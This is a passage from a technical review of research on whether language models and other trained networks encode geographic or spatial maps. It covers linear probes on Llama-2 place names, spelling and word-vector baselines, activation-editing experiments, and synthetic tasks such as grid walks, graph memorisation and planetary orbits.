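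But the theory of word co-occurrence predicts much the same pattern, because a few low-frequency waves put places in roughly the right order, while it takes many more to form a linear coordinate. We therefore cannot use the gap to tell a map from a by-product of word statistics.

### What the spelling of a name reveals

Part of the score does not require a language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) split each place name into fragments of two to four characters and predicted the coordinates from the fragment counts alone. On the same held-out places, these predictions reached an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States.

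That is less surprising given that a name's spelling often shows which language it comes from, and some names in the dataset include a region. About a quarter of the world places originally included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the state's token. But the state's name is still in the text, and attention can carry it to the last token.

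The Llama-2 probes clearly beat spelling for the world and the United States. Llama-2-70B closes 77% of the gap between 0.61 and a perfect score for the world, and 75% of the corresponding gap for the United States. The probes do not clearly beat spelling for New York City, where spelling alone reaches 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). Llama-2-70B's score of 0.36 falls inside that interval, and the smallest model's 0.22 falls below it.

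Gurnee and Tegmark found that the largest model's advantage over the others was greatest on New York, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that many of the New York names contain boroughs or numbers, and a larger model may simply make better use of those clues. The result therefore does not show that Llama-2 has a detailed map of the city.

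### Holding out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their own objection that a probe could assemble the world map from country labels. They left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest and checked where it put places in the missing country.

They scored the result by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of other places whose predicted positions fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5. The measure penalises a 500-kilometre error more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

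For Llama-2-70B, the error was 0.071 when the probe was trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it was not. The same test gave 0.121 and 0.188 for American states. For New York boroughs, it gave 0.262 and 0.433, which is not far from guessing.

The probe was less accurate on countries missing from its training data but still did much better than chance. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, these countries lay in roughly the right direction from the centre of the data but not in the right place, which they describe as correct relative position without correct absolute position. They interpret this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

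The caution is justified. The test is evidence against a code in which each country's feature is unrelated to all the others, because a probe fitted without Senegal would then have no basis for placing it. But a model probably also has features for West Africa, French-speaking countries and the Sahel. The probe can learn where those belong from Mali and Guinea, and will then place Senegal somewhere nearby. Such partial clues would tend to give the right direction but the wrong position, which is the pattern in the plots. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features could explain their result.

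They ran a similar test on types of place, for instance by fitting the probe without any natural landmarks and then applying it to them. The largest model's error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. A probe fitted mostly on cities therefore works for lakes, so the model does not represent latitude separately for each. A shared coordinate frame would explain this, but so would regional features that apply to both.

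### Static vectors for the same places

Barenholtz repeated the world experiment with static word embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations, to test how much of the map can be recovered without a language model. The places, the split between training and held-out data, and the type of probe stayed the same. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors, taken from one of three widely used sets. Probes on these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59.

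The words closest to place names help explain how latitude and longitude can be read from word vectors. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in a particular direction. Names of places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of places farther west were closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". Similarity to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words is itself a coordinate.

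Averaged word vectors are a weak baseline because they cannot distinguish Liverpool in England from Liverpool in New York State. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector. The vector is trained to predict the words around links to the article and the articles it is linked to. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places that have such a vector. The third column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting the country's average from both, which measures how well each method orders places within their own country.

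| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

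Once we know which place a name refers to, fixed word associations are enough for an R² of 0.79. Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia-2.8B on coordinates, which is true of R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² squares the errors, so the largest ones weigh heavily, and two methods can score the same even though one is usually much closer. Both language models have a much lower median error than any of the static vectors.

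The comparison also favors the article vectors in two ways. A language model has to infer from the name which place is meant, whereas each article vector is already tied to a specific place. The vectors were also built from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof, not as a fair contest.

The later layers of the language models improve on static word vectors. Before any attention, the vector for the last token of a name in Llama-2-7B gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about the same as GloVe. Averaging the initial vectors of all the tokens in the name raises this only to 0.53 and 0.60. The rise to almost 0.9 must therefore come mostly from the model's later processing of the name. The number of dimensions does not explain the rise, since Llama-2-7B still reaches 0.86 and 0.87 when Barenholtz reduces its activations to 300 components,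 the size of the static vectors.

### Sorting places into countries

To find out what the language models' advantage consists of, Barenholtz calculated the score of a predictor that assigns every place the average position of its country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The predictor outperforms Llama-2-70B even though it has no information about where places are within a country. The district code in the hypothetical town also scored 0.96, so that example was less contrived than it may have seemed.

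Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for its country removes all information about position within countries, yet it raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. On the scale of the world, the scatter of the predictions within each country therefore adds more error than it removes.

A further experiment by Barenholtz suggests that the activations also encode where places are within countries, although the previous result alone would suggest that the map is mostly a list of countries. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country label, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected if the label accounted for most of the original probe's accuracy. Yet the new probe ordered places within their countries better than the original one had.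 In Llama-2-7B, the within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude.

Predictions within countries improve because removing the country information changes which errors the probe can reduce. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so fitting a probe to the full activations favors weights that get countries right, and the predictions are noisy at smaller scales. With the country information gone, the only error left to reduce is within countries. A correlation of 0.55 there accounts for about 30% of that 4%, or about 1% of the total variance, so it hardly shows in the overall R².

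Llama-2-7B's activations therefore encode more than which country a place is in. They also contain a fair amount of information about where in that country it is, which the original probe largely missed. Averaged word vectors share some of this information but not most of it. When Barenholtz also removed the part that those vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing the same amount of variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

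The objection about countries also applies to states and provinces. In a country as big as the United States, knowing each place's state would be enough to put places in roughly the right order, and many of the names in the dataset mention the state. Removing state and province labels in the same way would show whether any order remains within them. If the model has a real coordinate map, some order should remain at every scale where the model has learned about the places.

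### Holding out whole continents

Barenholtz also ran a harder held-out test, fitting the probe on four continents and applying it to the fifth. Every method failed. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average position. GloVe did even worse, at −0.52 and −0.89. When the Americas were left out of the fitting, Llama-2's median longitude error was 152 degrees, enough to put Chicago at the longitude of Uzbekistan.

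This is consistent with the earlier test with countries. The probe can interpolate between a missing country's neighbours, but has little to interpolate between when a whole continent is missing. Proximity error is also a less strict measure, because it depends only on which predictions are closest, whereas R² falls with every degree of error.

The failure is good evidence against a map in which longitude increases along a single straight direction in the activations from Alaska to New Zealand. If the model had such a direction, a probe fitted on the other continents should have found it and predicted longitudes correctly west of the Atlantic. But other kinds of map could fail the same test. If the model stored each place as a point on a three-dimensional globe, longitude would be an angle around the axis, and a linear formula that worked well from Lisbon to Tokyo would fail badly on the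 far side of the globe. A fairer test for this kind of map would hold out a continent and fit the probe to the globe's three coordinates.

Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even on held-out places, cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, but does not conclude that language models lack maps. The largest model Barenholtz tests is Llama-2-7B, and larger ones may order places better within countries or generalise to missing continents.

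### Looking for geography without fitting coordinates

One way to keep a probe from supplying the geometry is to compare distances directly. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this with two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. For each pair among 100 countries, they compared the distance between the models' activations with the distance on the ground.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged about 0.2, which means that, given any country and two others, the activations put the nearer one closer about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Chen and colleagues concede that these findings are "not highly robust or conclusive". However, a low τ does not rule out a map, because activations encode much besides location, and the other dimensions could easily obscure a good map confined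 to a few.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, instead used Moran's I, a measure from geography of whether a quantity takes similar values at nearby places. House prices in most cities, for example, would have a high Moran's I. The researchers ran 20,343 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern American states through Mistral-7B, and calculated Moran's I for every number in the activations at three layers. Of these numbers, 1,841 (about 15%) met the study's threshold for varying with location.

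Single numbers in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each activation as a combination of features, only a limited number of which can be active at once. Of its 32,768 features, only 67 passed the same threshold. De Sabbata and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes geography sparsely and diffusely.

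However, 99.53% of the features were never active for any place name. The 67 spatial features make up more than 40% of the about 150 that were. Their small share of all features mostly reflects an autoencoder that was far too large for the data.

The prompts are a bigger problem. Each one named the place's province, American state or country within the United Kingdom, as in "Loughborough, England", and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens. The average for every English place therefore includes the activations for "England", which would produce regional patterns even if the model encoded nothing about Loughborough.

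Some patterns go beyond the prompts. One feature is active across southern Italy and nearly silent elsewhere in the country, although the prompts named only individual provinces. Another is high in both north-eastern Italy and north-western England, and a third picks out big cities such as London, Milan and New York. In some of the original activations, values change gradually from the north of Italy to the south. The southern Italy feature still encodes membership in a group, though one larger than a province, while a gradual change is closer to what a coordinate map would need. Both raise Moran's I, so the statistic alone cannot distinguish them.

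### Changing the location inside the model

None of this shows that the models use the information. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs of use in individual neurons. They found some whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and whose activity follows latitude or longitude across cities, landmarks and other types of place. These "space neurons" arose from next-token prediction alone, and Gurnee and Tegmark call them very strong evidence that the model has learned spatial features and uses them.

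They then set two of the space neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten words whose predictions worsened most in each case. For one neuron, most of these words were codes from the Köppen climate classification. After a mention of a tropical savanna climate, the probability of the correct code fell by a factor of about eight. For the other neuron, the word was often "Europe", in sentences about its tallest volcanoes or oldest cities.

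The neurons evidently contribute to those predictions. But continents are groups of places, and climate zones roughly are too, so a model with only regional features would need them to predict these words. A stronger experiment would set a space neuron to a series of values and check whether the model's answers moved steadily across the map. Gurnee and Tegmark did this only for time. When they set one "time neuron" to different values, the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film or book changed.

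Chen and colleagues used a probe for latitude and longitude to edit the activation of a city's name in small steps, moving the probe's reading either towards the city's true position or away from it. In their first experiment, they measured the effect with a separate classifier, which they had trained to name the country from the model's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose when the edits moved the reading towards the true position and fell when they moved it away, while random changes had no effect. Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer.

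The researchers added the classifier themselves, so this shows only that the edits survive to the last layer. The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. Chen and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and edited the city's activation halfway through the network. Moving the activation eighty steps away from the true location cut next-word accuracy by 0.50, to nearly zero, while moving it eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.0018.

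This lopsided result is hard to explain if the model works out the country from coordinates. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already performing near its best. But if accuracy fell by 0.50 to almost nothing, the model must have started with about half the countries wrong. If it relied on its coordinates, correcting them should have fixed many of those answers. The large drop is less informative, because eighty steps in a harmful direction may produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, which could ruin the prediction whatever the direction represented. Random changes of the same size would have helped test this, but Chen and colleagues made them only in the experiment with the classifier.

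The choice of question is a further limitation, because someone who knows only each city's country can answer it perfectly. Success would therefore not be evidence for a map over a list of countries. Williams notes that both models were trained only to predict text, with no later training on human ratings. The edits also changed only the match with real geography, so they do not show whether a closer match with word statistics would have helped more.

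In a later experiment, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked a model for coordinates and other numbers, and looked for directions in its activations that predict its answers, whether or not they are correct. They found such directions for years of birth, populations, latitudes, longitudes and other properties, with a large part of the information in two or three dimensions. They then pushed the activations along each direction by varying amounts to see how the answers changed. Asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, Llama-2-13B gave the correct year, 1902, without any push, and years such as 1929, 1957 and 1968 as the push grew stronger.

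If the answers always rose with the strength of the push, the rank correlation between the two would be 1. For birth years it averaged 0.84 over 100 people not used to find the direction. For longitude it was only 0.55, among the weakest of the properties tested. Longitude is awkward because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, but Heinzerling and Inui note that it rises steadily almost everywhere else. They also suggest that pushing along a single direction may be too crude for a property that occupies several dimensions.

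This is better evidence of use than the experiments with GPT-Neo, because the answers move in both directions and in small steps. But it concerns only the recall of a number. Nobody tested whether the edit also changed the model's answers about which cities were nearby or which way to travel, as it should if the model derived those answers from coordinates.

The edits were not very specific either. Pushing Llama-2-13B along the direction for one property also shifted its answers about others, with an average correlation of 0.58. Some of this is expected, because people born later also die later. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the side effects were nearly as large as the intended effects, at 0.53 against 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a common scale from small to large numbers, which it converts into a year, a height or a longitude depending on the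 question. In that case, pushing along the "longitude" direction would partly just make the number bigger, without changing the place's position on any internal map.

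## Which training tasks produce a position code

Nobody can say which parts of a language model's training text, if any, rewarded it for encoding where places are. Artificial worlds avoid this problem because researchers who design the world and generate the training data can work out what information a perfect predictor would need, then look for it inside the model. They can also tell what the model has learned beyond that, and how much of the geometry they supplied themselves.

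### Predicting a walker's next step

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trains small transformers on random walks across a square grid. Each walk starts at the origin, takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must end at a fixed point, which is the origin in the basic version. All walks that meet these conditions are equally likely. The models see only the first eight moves, as tokens without coordinates, and learn to predict each move from the ones before it.

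The probability of a move is the share of all possible ways to finish the walk that begin with it:

P(move) = *N*(new position, steps left − 1) / *N*(current position, steps left)

where *N* counts the routes that reach the endpoint in exactly that many steps. Suppose the walker has gone right three times and up once. It is at (3, 1) with 16 steps left, and 91.6 million routes lead back to the origin. Of these, 32.2 million begin with a step left, so the probability of that move is 35%. The order of the first four moves makes no difference. Time does matter, because a walker at the same spot after eight steps has less time to get home, and the probability of a step left rises to 39%. Position and time together therefore contain everything in the past that helps to predict the rest of the walk. Statisticians call this a sufficient statistic.

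A single attention step can compute it. In the trained models, the attention head gave nearly equal weight to every move so far. Each move contributed a vector with one part for its direction and another for when it happened. The direction parts for left and right pointed opposite ways, as did those for up and down, so opposite moves cancelled out. If *r* is the vector for a step right and *u* the vector for a step up, three steps right and one up average to (3*r* + *u*)/4, or 0.75*r* + 0.25*u*. In general, after *t* steps,

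average of the direction parts = (*x*ₜ/*t*) *r* + (*y*ₜ/*t*) *u*

Attention weights add up to 1, so the head takes an average rather than a sum, which divides the coordinates by *t*. The timing parts average to a vector that depends only on *t*, and log *t* approximates it well.

Just after the first attention step, the activations contain little besides this code. In 36 transformers of different sizes, a linear probe recovered *x*ₜ/*t*, *y*ₜ/*t* and log *t* from them with a held-out R² between 0.84 and 0.99. The reverse fit, which predicts the whole activation from those three numbers, reached an R² of 0.86 to 0.99 in the main models.

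In the one-layer models, the attention output is also the only way earlier moves can affect the prediction. Here, unlike in most cases, we can therefore tell from the architecture alone that the model must use the information in that output.

Each model could in principle have memorised a separate prediction for every sequence, because there are at most 65,536 sequences of eight moves and training drew about 179 million samples. The researchers did not test longer walks, so we don't know how far the code extends beyond the training range.

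### From position to probabilities

The rest of the network has to turn the position code into the probability of each move. For walks that return to the origin, let *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*, so that every move changes both *u* and *v* by +1 or −1. With τ steps left,

P(move) = ¼ (1 − Δ*u* · *u*/τ)(1 − Δ*v* · *v*/τ)

where Δ*u* and Δ*v* are the two changes. For a step left from (3, 1) with 16 steps left, both changes are −1, and the formula gives ¼ × 1.25 × 1.125, or 35% as before.

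A transformer's last step produces logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. Taking the logarithm of this formula leaves two quantities for the network to compute, artanh(*u*/τ) and artanh(*v*/τ), where artanh rises more and more steeply as its input approaches 1. To get them from the attention output, the network has to multiply by *t*, divide by the number of steps left, and apply artanh. The MLP, the part of each layer that transforms each vector separately, performs these steps. After the MLP, the R² for the position code drops to between 0.71 and 0.86 in the basic version of the task.

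Models were also trained on two harder versions of the task. In one, the walk ends at either of two points, four steps to the left or right of the start. In the other, obstacles block four squares near the start. Before the MLP, models trained on different versions had almost the same geometry, scoring mostly 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity measure whose maximum is 1. Their geometries diverged after the MLP, with the score between the basic-version models and the one-layer obstacle models falling from 0.82 to 0.43. All the models thus compute the walker's position in much the same way and then adapt it to their own task.

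Predicting only the next move requires less than the full position. At three squares in the obstacle version, (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), the walker can go only up or down, with equal probability. The best prediction is the same at all three, yet the activations after attention still differ between them. The researchers attribute this to the architecture, because attention can easily average the moves, and the average gives the full position whether or not the next prediction depends on it.

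Recurrent networks support this explanation. They read one move at a time and carry a single hidden state forward, so they cannot look back at earlier moves. A perfect recurrent predictor must distinguish the three squares in its hidden state, because later predictions depend on which one the walker was at. The researchers trained 60 such networks, and all but the smallest ones on the obstacle version predicted about as well as the transformers. Probes could read position and time from their hidden states too, but the three numbers explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in those states, which mixed position with other information.

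Any network that predicts these walks perfectly has to work out position and time in some form, but it can do so without a separate, tidy position code.

The code is also a limited map. All the walks share a starting point, so displacement from the start is the same as position on the grid. The code for a place changes with time. For example, the code for (3, 1) is (0.75, 0.25) after four steps and (0.375, 0.125) after eight. Later layers can correct for this because they also have access to the time step, but subtracting two codes from different moments does not give the displacement between the places. The code locates only the walker, since the grid has no named places whose positions it could relate to each other.

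### Exploring and finding the shortest route

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on walks around a 4×4 grid. Each place had a random two-letter label, so a walk reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The labels changed with every walk, so a model could not memorise where each label was and had to infer it from the moves.

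One model was trained on random walks of 120 steps to predict each direction and each place name. Position is useful for both predictions. With only 16 places on the grid, a walk that long keeps returning to places it has already visited. After going north, west, south and east, for example, the walker is back where it began, and the model must produce the name that place had before. To predict directions, the model must also track how close the walker is to the edge of the grid, because the edge limits which direction can come next.

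A linear probe recovered the coordinates of places from this model with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1, rising to 0.93 at layer 8. The directions for east–west and north–south were almost perpendicular. By layers 11 and 12, places clustered instead by which moves were available. Each corner formed its own cluster, places along the edges grouped with others that allowed the same moves, and the four central places merged into one cluster. These late layers are used to predict a direction, and that prediction doesn't depend on which central place the walker is at. As in the grid walkers, a code for possible moves replaces the position code near the output.

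Baumgartner and colleagues tested at which layer the model stops needing the past direction tokens. They set the activations of all these tokens to zero at the input to a chosen layer, then had the model complete closed loops of 4 to 12 steps. The model almost always failed when they did this in the early layers, but succeeded every time from layer 8 onwards. By then, the model has evidently moved the information about directions into other tokens.

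This agrees well with the probe but does not show that the model uses coordinates to close loops. A transition graph stored in the same tokens would also survive the loss of the direction tokens. The researchers did not edit the coordinates to test whether the model uses them.

The same model does not always rely on position. After two or three steps, all its predicted moves were valid because it strongly favoured reversing the last move, which is always possible. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30, once the walk had revealed more of the grid.

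Baumgartner and colleagues trained other models to write out a shortest path between two places on a grid. Each model was given a walk that revealed the grid, then a start and a goal. The model trained on walks that visited every place exactly once gave nearly identical activations to places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. It solved its own task perfectly but failed completely when the walk had a different length. A version trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps was over 97% accurate on walks in that range, but its activations never formed a clean grid. Both models depended on the direction tokens throughout their layers.

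The difference makes sense given what each task requires. To plan a shortest route, a model needs the displacement from start to goal, such as two steps east and one north, and the names of the places on the way. A relative-position encoding can provide this information without locating the start or the goal on the grid.

The comparison does not show that exploration itself caused the difference, because the exploring model learned from every step of a 120-step walk, while the route-finding models learned only from the answers, which averaged about four places. The evidence that their representations differ also comes from plots of the strongest principal components, which would not show a position code in weaker ones. Models trained on Manhattan taxi routes show a similar difference between random walks and shortest paths.

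### Learning from distances and directions

Text about places usually gives facts about pairs of places and rarely describes walks. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 places over an imaginary square city, 100 kilometres on each side. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another but never mentioned coordinates.

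A distance and a bearing together give a full displacement, which determines far more than a distance alone. If the school is 1.4 kilometres south-east of home and the zoo is 1.4 kilometres north-west of home, the zoo is 2.8 kilometres north-west of the school. A set of 1,023 such facts is enough to fix the whole map if it connects all the places. The training data covered about 419,000 pairs, 80% of the total. On the remaining pairs, the model's average error was 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. With 40% of the pairs in training, the errors rose to 2.63% and 5.36%.

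Xia and colleagues then probed the model's final activation for each place name. A nonlinear probe located held-out places to within 1.2 kilometres on average, with an R² that rounded to 1.00. A linear probe had R² values of 0.97 and 0.99 for the two axes, but its average error was 5 kilometres. On the original model, which had not been trained on the city, the nonlinear probe's average error was 39 kilometres.

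The geometry is visible even without a probe. Distances between the activations had a rank correlation of 0.905 with distances in the city, and angles between places had a correlation of 0.839. After further training, the model could also judge whether a place lay inside a circle or triangle defined by other places, with accuracies of about 96% to 99%. By these measures, this map is much better than any found in an ordinary language model.

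A second version of the experiment shows that the model does not have to build such a map to answer questions about new pairs. Xia and colleagues trained the same base model only on questions and answers, counting only errors in the answers. It predicted the held-out pairs even more accurately, with errors of 0.003% and 0.025%. But the nonlinear probe recovered coordinates with an R² of only 0.46 and 0.53, and the correlation between activation distances and city distances fell to 0.07.

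They attribute this to the fact that errors in predicting the place names no longer affected training, so nothing directly shaped the activations there. They conclude that predicting relations between places does not strictly require well-organised activations for individual places. The model may still have computed positions elsewhere, because the probe read only the final activation for each name. But the experiment shows that a model can answer almost perfectly without having a clear map where researchers usually look for one.

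In a later stage, Xia and colleagues trained the model on descriptions of the fastest routes, such as "go north on r1 for 2km". The nonlinear probe could then read the traveller's position at every step with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for a linear one. The researchers also took 10,000 routes that the model had predicted correctly and replaced one road in each with a different one. The model's next choice of road was valid only 12% of the time, though it recovered much better at places where routes in the training data often turned. Although the probe could read position accurately, the model evidently could not use that information to navigate from an unfamiliar spot.

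### Learning only which places connect

A global layout can appear even when the training task includes no distances or directions. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise a graph one link at a time, by producing a neighbour of a given node.

The obvious way to do this is with a lookup table. Each node gets an arbitrary vector, and a separate matrix *W* records the links, so that the score for going from *u* to *v* is

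Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

where Φ(*u*) is the vector for node *u*. Two nodes that are two links apart are then no more alike than two at opposite ends of the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory. What they found instead they call geometric memory, where the score in its simplest form is just the dot product of the nodes' own vectors:

Φ(*u*)ᵀ Φ(*v*)

The training task requires linked nodes to have similar vectors. The vectors end up reflecting how many links separate any two nodes, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

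This layout appears to help with planning. In one task, many separate paths branch out from a central node, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. It has to choose the right branch first, which seems to require tracing every link back from the endpoint. The model had memorised all the links and seen some complete paths, but not the test paths. It succeeded even on very large graphs, whereas earlier models given the graph in their prompt had failed on small ones. If nodes on the same branch have similar vectors, choosing the branch takes only one comparison.

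Models that learned only the links also developed the geometry, so the planning task cannot explain it. Learning the links requires only a transition graph, not a spatial layout. The researchers also did not find that limited model capacity was responsible, since the layout emerged even when a lookup table would have been just as compact. In a simpler network, they trace it to the way training strengthens the graph's leading eigenvectors, but they leave open why it happens in transformers.

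Distances in this layout are measured in links rather than metres. But if the graph were a city's street grid, its leading eigenvectors would be slowly varying waves like those from word co-occurrence, and a linear probe could turn them into coordinates. We therefore cannot tell from a good probe score on a regular grid whether a model has learned anything about length.

### Putting the location into the input

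Some researchers who want a model to have a map supply the geometry themselves. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Chu, Wang and colleagues trained three language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. They compared several ways of giving the models a location, including latitude and longitude as text, the label of a grid square, and a code of 144 numbers that changes smoothly across the city.

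Text coordinates gave the best results overall at locations from the training data, but the continuous code usually did better in regions withheld from training. The researchers scored each description by its similarity in meaning to the real one. For withheld parts of Los Angeles, the continuous code raised the score from 0.533 to 0.552 for the model GPT-OSS, but only from 0.542 to 0.545 for Gemma 4. Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521.

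The grid labels scored below 0.5 in the same regions, worse than copying. The label of a withheld square is new to the model and doesn't show which squares are nearby, as with the district labels in the hypothetical town.

Chu and colleagues also trained probes to recover latitude and longitude from the models' activations. The continuous code often gave lower errors than text coordinates, which they interpret as a sign that it helps the model organise geography spatially. But the code is computed from the exact coordinates, so recovering them later shows that several layers of processing preserved the information, not that the model inferred any locations. The results in withheld regions are better evidence because they show that the model can use the code's smoothness to make predictions about new places.

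### Self-motion and the dispute over grid cells

Animals can keep track of where they are by adding up their own movements, a process called path integration. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, used path integration to improve the maps in a model that learns to predict the next image as it moves through a Minecraft world. During training, the model also had to match the position estimates of a separate path-integration network.

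In three environments, this reduced the error in decoded position by 14%, 5% and 16%. In one environment with two identical-looking rooms, it also cut the error in predicted images by 42%. Giving the model its velocity cut the image error by 43%, but did not reliably improve the position estimates. A model can therefore use information about movement to predict the next image better without having a more accurate map.

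Yu and colleagues describe self-motion as a constraint on the representation, not as explicit supervision. However, they first trained the path-integration network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which they calculated from the true position at each moment. They then froze that network and used its output as a target, so the model indirectly received positional geometry from its designers. The effect also depended on the matching rule. In the world with identical rooms, one version reduced the position error from 0.0497 to 0.0427, while another increased it to 0.0512.

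An earlier dispute in neuroscience concerned the same issue. Grid cells are neurons that fire at locations forming a regular hexagonal pattern across the environment. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network on path integration (tracking position from movement) and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that grid cells might be a natural solution to tracking position. But the network's training targets were simulated place cells. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later showed mathematically how the form of those targets can produce hexagonal patterns, particularly when each place cell has an inhibitory region around its centre and the network's activity cannot be negative. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks and found that most learned to track position without developing grid cells. The patterns depended on specific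 choices about the targets and other details, some of which researchers had made with the desired result in mind.

Yu and colleagues trained five versions of a path-integration network on the same task and the same targets, with an inhibitory surround for each place cell. The versions differed in whether their units sent spikes, whether the spikes could vary in size, and whether the spike threshold was learnable. The table gives each network's error as a fraction of the basic spiking network's error.

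| Network | Relative error | Spatial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Basic spiking | 1.00 | No clear grid |
| Spiking, learnable thresholds | 0.51 | Hexagonal |
| Spiking, variable spike size | 0.46 | No clear grid |
| Continuous activity, no spikes | 0.40 | Square |
| Spiking, both additions | 0.32 | Hexagonal |

The most accurate network has hexagonal patterns, but the other hexagonal network is less accurate than the network with square patterns and one of the networks with no grid. Path integration requires a network to track position, but it does not determine what the position code looks like, even when the targets are identical.

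### Planetary orbits

A researcher's choices can also make geometry harder to learn. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens of planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but the researchers found no sign of gravitational force in its representations. It became a prominent example of a model that predicts well without learning the underlying law.

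*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token with its own random starting vector. Before training, neighbouring intervals were therefore no more related than distant ones, and the model had to learn from the data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501.

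The trained token vectors encoded the planet's position only roughly. A linear probe recovered each coordinate from them with an R² of about 0.86, and when Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit as the vectors represented it, the circle broke up into four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance from the sun, which is hard to calculate from positions that imprecise. Later layers, which the probe did not test, may have located the planet more precisely, since the model could hardly have predicted its path so well otherwise.

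To find out what improves the map, Liu and colleagues trained small models on a simpler problem, a point that oscillates along a line. With *D* training tokens and *V* intervals, the share of the variance that the probe missed was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Halving the number of intervals cut the missing share by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data cut it by a factor of about 2.2. Increasing the vectors beyond eight dimensions helped very little. In bigger experiments, extra data helped less, but reducing the intervals from 7,000 to 128 still improved the map greatly. Too few intervals make the predictions coarse, so an intermediate number works best.

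The coordinates can instead be entered as ordinary numbers, which puts the map directly into the input. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the model fed its own predictions back in, sometimes until the simulated planet fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model more robust, and it then outperformed the models that used tokens.

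Even with the map in the input, the gravitational law did not emerge clearly. When the model had access to up to 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The model seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. When the researchers limited the model to the two most recent positions, the scores reversed, to 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

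Newton's laws explain why the limit has this effect. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δ*t*²

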